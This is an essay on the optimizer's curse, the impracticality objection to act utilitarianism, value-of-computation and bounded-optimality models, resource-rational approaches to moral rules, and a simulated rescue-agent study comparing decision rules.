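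Smith and Winkler give an example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, in which three options are each worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an agent who chooses that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The effect is smaller when the true values are far apart, as Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) confirms, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate despite the errors.

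Suppose the true values of ten options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation. The variances add up to 2, so the estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks worth about 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.18. Half of the variance in the estimates is error, so on average the winner is really worth half of that, or 1.09. With a thousand options, it would look worth about 4.6 and be worth about 2.3. Searching more options still leads to a better choice on average, but it also widens the gap between the winner's estimated value and its true value.

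The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. If true values have mean *m* and variance *v*, and an estimate's error has variance *e*, Bayes's rule gives

corrected estimate = m + v / (v + e) × (estimate − m)

With *m* = 0 and both variances equal to 1, the correction halves every estimate. The winner's corrected estimate is 1.09, which equals its average true value. Picking the highest corrected estimate causes no further disappointment on average, because each one is already the option's expected value given the evidence, including the evidence that made one option the winner.

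The correction can change how the options rank, but only if their error variances differ. Suppose the agent estimates that treatment P is worth 2, with an error variance of 1, and that treatment Q is worth 3, with an error variance of 4. The corrected values are 1 for P and 0.6 for Q, so she should choose P.

The correction works only if the prior is right. Suppose she thinks true values have a standard deviation of 3 when the actual figure is 1. She then multiplies the winning estimate by 0.9 instead of 0.5 and expects 1.96 from an option worth 1.09. She also values P at 1.8 and Q at 2.08, so she chooses Q, the worse treatment. If she instead assumes a standard deviation of 0.5, she expects only 0.44 from the winning option and may turn it down for a sure option worth 0.8.

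She can partly check her prior against the estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler, and another paper a year later, both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis to learn about the prior from the whole group of options. If the errors have a variance of 1 and the estimates have a variance of about 2, the true values probably have a variance of about 1, not 9. This works well for a thousand similar drugs, but badly for three, or for an option so unlike the others that their values are little evidence of its own.

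## When a consequentialist should not calculate

A doctor who stops to work out the best treatment keeps her patient waiting, and she may miscalculate. Most utilitarians therefore advise people not to calculate in everyday life. Their critics think a moral theory that people can't apply is flawed.

### The impracticality objection

Feldman describes critics who think a moral theory ought to be practical and "action-guiding". Their argument has five steps:

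1. A moral theory is correct only if people can usually use it to find out what they ought to do.
2. To use act utilitarianism in this way, a person has to find out which of her possible acts would lead to the most welfare.
3. People usually can't find this out.
4. So people usually can't use act utilitarianism to find out what they ought to do.
5. So act utilitarianism is not correct.

The standard reply rejects premise 1. The philosopher R. Eugene Bales argued in 1971 that act utilitarianism is an account of what makes acts right, and that this account can be correct even if it is useless for making decisions. Similarly, the most profitable portfolio is the one that will earn the most, but "buy the shares that will rise the most" is useless advice.

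R. M. Hare developed this reply into a two-level theory, in which people should follow simple moral rules in ordinary life and reason about consequences when they choose the rules or when the rules conflict. Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist", who wants her life to do as much good as possible and therefore often acts from affection or habit.

The doctor can't act on this reply until someone tells her which procedure to use. A utilitarian will recommend the one that leads to the most welfare, but identifying it requires comparing the consequences of adopting different procedures. If the doctor can't know the distant effects of one prescription, she can hardly know those of a lifelong habit. J. J. C. Smart suggested that the effects of an act fade with time, like ripples on a pond, but admitted that he couldn't prove it.

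This difficulty is serious if the best procedure depends on actual consequences, but smaller if it depends on expected consequences, because effects that are equally likely to be good or bad cancel out. People can also observe the nearer effects of a habit more easily than those of a single act, because a habit produces many cases.

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, worries instead that you can follow the procedure consequentialists recommend and still act wrongly by the act-consequentialist criterion. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You follow the recommended rule against lying and admit that you did. Your boss is annoyed, whereas a lie would have done no harm and nobody would have found out, so telling the truth was wrong by that criterion.

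Act consequentialists usually hold that people should blame someone only when blaming does the most good. It could then be right to blame someone for an act that the recommended procedure selected, even if the act was also right. Hooker grants that this is consistent but finds it extremely counterintuitive, because he thinks only wrong acts can deserve blame.

Hooker prefers rule-consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected consequences if most people internalised it. On this view, telling your boss the truth is right. Critics call the theory incoherent, since anyone who cares about consequences should break a rule when that does more good. Hooker answers that his case for the theory rests on how well it fits our moral convictions, not on a commitment to maximise the good. This answer won't help someone who became a consequentialist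 because she thinks only consequences matter.

Rule-consequentialism isn't easy to apply either. To find the best code, someone has to predict what would happen if nearly everyone accepted each candidate, including the time and effort needed to teach it. An act consequentialist can reduce the problem of blame more simply, by excusing people who followed the best procedure.

### Is expected utility easier to use?

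Some utilitarians answer the objection by changing premise 2, so that people need only find the act with the highest expected utility. Feldman argues that this makes the problem worse. He writes out the procedure in nine steps and argues that a real doctor couldn't complete even the first, listing her alternatives.

Later steps require a value for every possible outcome, and Feldman takes an outcome to be a complete way the world might go. In one outcome from his example, the patient feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. The doctor has no idea what number to give this outcome. Asking only for her personal opinion of its value and probability doesn't help, because she has never thought about it and has no opinion.

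Defenders of expected utility, including Smart, reply that rough estimates are good enough. Feldman answers that people who judge acts by their actual outcomes can say the same, because if guessing is allowed, the doctor may as well guess which act will in fact turn out best.

In the drug case, a doctor who guesses which drug will turn out best picks B or C, while one who makes even a crude estimate of expected utilities picks A. Feldman is right that nobody can carry out all nine steps, but a rough version of the procedure can still be a much better guide than guessing the actual outcome.

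He also denies that maximising expected utility is what makes a person blameless. One of his doctors has been drinking, gives up on his calculations and hands over the first bottle in his drawer, which happens to have the highest expected utility. Another calculates carefully, but a burst of solar radiation makes his pocket calculator malfunction and he prescribes the wrong drug. We would blame only the first. A consequentialist can agree, because blaming carelessness makes doctors more careful, while blaming bad luck achieves nothing.

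Feldman thinks people who don't know what to do should sometimes ask an expert, follow conventional morality, or toss a coin. He would recommend calculating only in unusual cases, such as when a doctor has a few treatments to compare, can look up their success rates and side effects, and is in no hurry.

### Choosing a procedure by its consequences

A consequentialist should judge a decision procedure by the total effect of people using it, not by how often it finds the best act. Hooker compares two procedures that each lead to 1,000 acts. The first produces 990 of the best possible acts and 10 disasters, while the second never finds the best act but always comes close. Suppose each disaster, such as giving a fatal drug instead of a cure, loses 1,100 points and each near miss loses 1. The first procedure then loses 11,000 points and the second loses 1,000.

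Fixed rules do well when people misjudge their own cases. Suppose a doctor feels 99 per cent sure that her patient has condition 1. She calculates an expected value of 89 for drug B and 70 for drug A, so she prescribes B. But if only 95 per cent of the patients she feels this sure about have condition 1, drug B's expected value is 45. Always giving such patients drug A would then be better by 25 points per patient. If her confidence were justified, this rule would be worse by 19 points per patient.

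Rules also let people rely on one another. Hooker points out that if we knew others would steal or break promises whenever they convinced themselves it was for the best, we would spend much of our effort protecting ourselves. He adds that personal bias makes people underestimate the harm they do to others. Rules do worse in cases their makers didn't foresee, so he includes a rule that allows people to break the others to prevent a disaster.

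**Two-level thinking** suits an agent who can recognise when to calculate instead of following rules. A doctor might follow standard guidelines for most patients, and calculate when two guidelines conflict or when she is writing new ones. When she writes guidelines, she has time to check her work, and the result affects many patients. The main risk is that a biased doctor may set the guidelines aside whenever it suits her.

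**Satisficing** means taking the first option that is good enough, and it is useful when searching uses a lot of time or other resources. Suppose a doctor has a very long list of treatments, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and she loses 2 points for each one she examines. If she examines 30 and picks the best, she can expect a treatment worth 96.8, but she loses 60 points by searching, which leaves 36.8. If she takes the first treatment worth at least 80, she will examine five on average and get one worth 90 on average, which leaves 80. No other stopping rule does better on average. When she has found a treatment worth exactly 80, examining another gives her a 0.2 chance of improving on it by 10 on average, so her expected gain is 2 points, the same as she loses by examining it.

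Some philosophers also defend satisficing as a criterion of rightness. According to Eggleston, Michael Slote holds that an act can be right because its consequences are good enough, even if the agent could have done better. Philip Pettit objects that it is irrational to choose an outcome one admits is worse. His objection doesn't apply to the doctor with the long list, because she doesn't turn down any treatment she knows to be better. Her choice fits Robert Goodin's reading of satisficing as maximising when time and information are scarce.

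**Heuristics** are shortcuts that ignore some of the information, such as considering only the drugs that colleagues usually prescribe. They work best when the options are nearly equal or when more information wouldn't improve the estimates much. If two ointments differ by 2 points, a doctor who tosses a coin loses 1 point on average, so she shouldn't compare them if doing so would lose more than that. Hooker gives the example of someone who walks to work while deciding which of two cheap bicycles to buy. If walking takes 45 minutes longer each day than cycling, he loses about 15 hours over a month of research, which is probably worth far more than the difference between the bicycles.

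### What a calculation is worth

These comparisons treat thinking as an act with costs and benefits. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made the idea exact in the early 1990s. In the form given by *Learning to select computations* (2017), the value of doing a computation *c* when one's beliefs are *b* is

VOC(c, b) = (expected improvement in the decision from doing *c* and then continuing optimally) − (cost of those computations)

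The agent does the computation with the highest value, updates her beliefs, and repeats this until no computation has a positive value. Then she acts on her beliefs. This treats thinking as a Markov decision process whose states are the agent's beliefs and whose actions are computations.

In the drug case, the two-test plan is worth 14.4 points more than giving drug A at once, but the doctor can't know this before she has worked it out. Suppose she believes that working out a plan of tests would gain 14.4 points in one case out of ten and nothing in the other nine. Her expected gain from calculating is then 1.44 points, before subtracting any harm from the delay. She should calculate if the delay does 1 point of harm, but if it does 2, she should give drug A at once, even though this is the one case in ten where calculating would have led to a better result.

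*Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that an agent who thinks optimally does, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. If perfect information about the doctor's plans is worth 1.44 points to her and each step of reasoning loses her 0.1 points, she should expect to take at most about 14 steps.

*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the value of computation as intractable to calculate in general, and presents an approximation in which the agent values each computation as if it were her last. This can make her stop thinking too soon, just as a doctor who looks only one test ahead never orders the first of two tests that are useful only together.

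Deciding whether to calculate also leads to a regress. The doctor used the figure of one case in ten to make that decision, and she would have to go through her records to check it. To decide whether checking is worth the time, she needs another estimate, and then has to ask whether making that estimate is worthwhile. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes the result as an unending series of "ever-costlier reasoning problems". Even the first stage can be very hard. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows that dividing thinking time among several problems is NP-complete, and that choosing a limited number of thoughts or observations to find out the state of the world is PSPACE-hard.

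In practice, it can help to reason a little about one's own reasoning. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), an agent who does this perfectly will often do worse than one who doesn't do it at all, because she reaches the same answer with more computation, but an agent who does a moderate amount can beat both. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) uses mathematical models to find how much effort should go to this kind of reasoning, and concludes that the best amount is sometimes little or none. The agent avoids the regress here only because researchers solved the models for her in advance.

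### Judging the program instead of the choice

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, build on this idea of solving the problem in advance. They reject the standard of always choosing the act with the highest expected utility, because no real machine can meet it. They also reject the standard of eventually finding the choice that would have been best at the start, since a chess program that meets it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Finding the best sequence of thoughts for each decision leads back to the regress. They propose to judge the whole program that the agent runs:

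best program = the program *l* that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs that machine *M* can run

V(l, M, E) is the average utility when *M* runs the program *l* in the environments *E*, weighted by how likely each environment is. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if it runs the program with the highest V. Slowness already lowers V, because patients get worse, or the chess clock runs out, while the program is running.

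Suppose that one patient in ten has a disease with a reliable test, like the one in the drug case, and that no plan is better than drug A for the other patients. Checking whether a reliable test exists subtracts 0.1 points, and working out the best plan subtracts 2.

| Program | Average result |
| --- | --- |
| Give drug A to everyone | 70.00 |
| Work out the best plan for every patient | 69.44 |
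| Check for a reliable test, and work out the best plan if there is one | 71.14 |
| Check for a reliable test. If there is one, test twice and treat if the results agree. Otherwise give drug A | 71.34 |

The last program is the best of the four. A doctor who follows it never asks whether to calculate, so no regress begins. The third program does include a decision about whether to calculate, but all four programs are compared only by their overall results, so the steps of thinking within a program don't need separate justification.

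The best program also depends on the deadline. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the deadline always comes after 8 seconds, the agent should use the slowest procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure has an average quality of 0.21, because it often fails to finish. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one averages 0.25.

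Russell and Subramanian's approach leaves a lot of work to the designer, who has to know how common each kind of case is, what the outcomes are worth and how much delay reduces their value, and then has to find the best program. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Russell and Subramanian construct optimal agents only for simple machines that run a fixed series of procedures, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer designs. Their results on learning the procedures from examples also assume that the mix of cases stays the same, which may be false if the agent's behaviour changes it.

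They therefore propose a looser standard. A program is *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor would make it do at least as well as any rival on sufficiently complex problems. To meet this standard, the designer doesn't need to know the pattern of deadlines, though she still has to supply the utilities. She can build a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. In their example, this program matches one designed for the actual pattern of deadlines if its machine is four times as fast.

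The designer also has to decide when to stop looking for a better program, so the regress can begin again with her. She is in a better position than the doctor because she does her thinking once and the benefit recurs with each patient. If finding the last program in the table used up 1,000 points, its gains over giving everyone drug A would make up for that after 747 patients.

### Moral rules as stored results

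Psychologists apply similar reasoning to people. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that in resource-rational analysis, the agent's utility function includes a penalty for thinking. A habit that looks like a mistake may therefore be a sensible way to save effort.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, extend the idea to moral rules. Their contractualist ideal is that people should do what everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time. Real bargaining is slow, so they argue that an AI system should choose among methods that use fewer resources, such as simulating the bargain, asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or following a rule that stores the result of earlier bargains. In a footnote, they add that the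 utilitarian ideal also takes a lot of computation, and that utilitarians could look for approximations to it.

They suggest choosing the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains in utility) − (cost of the method)

Maximising the product of people's gains is a standard solution to bargaining problems. One attraction is that multiplying any one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which bargain scores highest. Subtracting a cost from the product removes this advantage. Suppose a simple rule gives two people gains of 2 and 3 at no cost, while a simulated bargain gives them 4 and 5 but has a cost of 10. The rule scores 6 and the simulation scores 20 − 10 = 10. If all the utilities and the cost are divided by 10, the rule scores 0.06 and the simulation scores 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the rule now scores higher. Levine and colleagues present the formula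 as only one way to make their proposal exact. A utilitarian who adds up gains avoids this problem, but she needs a common scale for different people's utilities.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) argues that an agent with limited resources can save effort by reducing *breadth*, the number of individuals and interactions she keeps track of, or *depth*, the number of steps she looks ahead. Individuals she groups together must get the same treatment. Suppose a doctor knows that Ann has condition 1 and Bob has condition 2. If she treats them separately, she can cure both, for a total of 200. If she treats them as one group, the best she can do is give both drug A, for a total of 140. The paper calls this loss of 60 *moral regret*, the shortfall from what an unlimited agent would achieve.

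Usually nobody knows what an unlimited agent would achieve, so nobody can calculate a strategy's regret. But two strategies can still be compared, because the unlimited agent's result cancels out and the difference in their regret equals the difference in their results. A hospital can find out which of two guidelines has less regret by comparing how patients do under each.

Kanwal and colleagues conclude that ethical theories are efficient strategies for different conditions "rather than competing accounts of moral truth". Their model doesn't support this, because it defines the true moral value of a course of action as a discounted sum of welfare over time. If that definition is right, a consequentialist theory is true and other theories are at best useful approximations to it. Someone who thinks that lying is wrong in itself isn't claiming that honesty is an efficient way to increase welfare.

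### Can morality demand what nobody can compute?

Stenseke proposes a *moral tractability thesis*, which says that computational tractability limits moral behaviour, problem-solving and thought. He uses it to narrow down theories in psychology, since people can't be doing intractable calculations in their heads, and to judge ethical theories. A theory meant to guide action shouldn't require agents to solve problems that are intractable given their resources, and philosophers should revise any theory that does.

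A defender of the standard reply to the impracticality objection can accept this thesis and keep act utilitarianism. The thesis applies to theories meant to guide action, and she offers hers as a criterion of rightness. A criterion can be correct even if nobody can meet it. In chess, if only one move forces a win, it is the best move even if no player or computer will ever find it.

Limiting what is right to what people can compute would also have the strange result that a doctor could escape a duty to find the best treatment by leaving her computer switched off. Stenseke might answer that she ought to switch it on, but presumably this is because her patients would then do better, and that reason depends on the standard he wanted to limit. His hope that the thesis will pick out the theory with "the highest possible moral value" for an agent's resources has the same problem, because ranking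 the theories that people can follow requires a measure of moral value that doesn't depend on what they can compute.

The thesis is more convincing as a guide to blame, another use Stenseke suggests. A doctor who misses the best combination of 20 interacting drugs has failed at a task nobody could have completed, whereas one who gives a fatal drug because she didn't multiply two numbers could easily have done better. But tractability is too coarse a test for blame, because it describes how the work grows as problems get larger, while blame depends on whether this doctor could have solved this problem in the time she had. Stenseke stresses that moral competence varies greatly with an agent's resources and situation, and he leaves open what counts as a reasonable model of human thought.

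### A rescue agent that doesn't look ahead

An agent can do badly by calculating only one step at a time, as a simulation in *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) shows. The simulation sent rescue vehicles into 1,000 randomly generated maps, each a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims and five hazard zones. A vehicle had orders to rescue one particular victim, could carry two at a time, and had 45 units of time to reach each victim before it was too late.

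The "utilitarian" agent scores a situation by adding 100 points for each victim delivered to safety and 50 for each one on board, then subtracting 100 for each death. It also subtracts points for time and exposure to hazards. When it comes within five cells of another victim, it changes course to pick that victim up if doing so would raise its present score.

Suppose the agent is on its way to John and notices Sheila five cells away, with no hazards between them. Picking her up adds 50 points and takes 5 units of time, for a net gain of 45, so the agent turns aside. If John then dies because of the delay, the score falls by 100, but this happens after the moment the agent evaluates. If it evaluated what happens to both victims through to the end, it would find that saving Sheila and losing John scores the same as the reverse, apart from time and hazards.

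A "dutiful" agent uses the same scores but avoids hazards, and detours only if it can still reach its assigned victim in time. In the first experiment, entering a hazard cell took five extra units of time. The dutiful agent rescued more victims on average than any of the other four agents, and completed 81.2 per cent of its assigned rescues. The utilitarian agent had the lowest completion rate.

In the second experiment, hazards took no extra time. The dutiful agent completed 81.1 per cent of its assigned rescues and the utilitarian agent 63.3 per cent. An agent that had the same scores and avoided hazards, but didn't check whether it could still reach its assigned victim, completed 50.7 per cent. It also rescued fewer victims in total, averaging 1.36 against the dutiful agent's 1.54.

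The results reveal a limit in how far the agent looks ahead, rather than the "limitations of purely utilitarian reasoning" that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues take them to reveal. A utilitarian would compare whole rescue plans. With five victims and room for two, there are only 25 ways to choose whom to collect on the first trip and in what order. If the agent knew where the victims were, it could compare them all almost instantly. The dutiful agent partly makes this comparison when it checks that it can still reach the assigned victim, because the check takes into account one later death that the utilitarian agent ignores.

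The rule against hazards helped only when hazards slowed the agent down. An agent that drove to its assigned victim completed 72.6 per cent of its rescues when hazards slowed it down, and all of them when they didn't. An agent that also avoided hazards completed about 81 per cent in both experiments. A designer choosing between the two by their consequences would need to know how long a hazard delays an agent.
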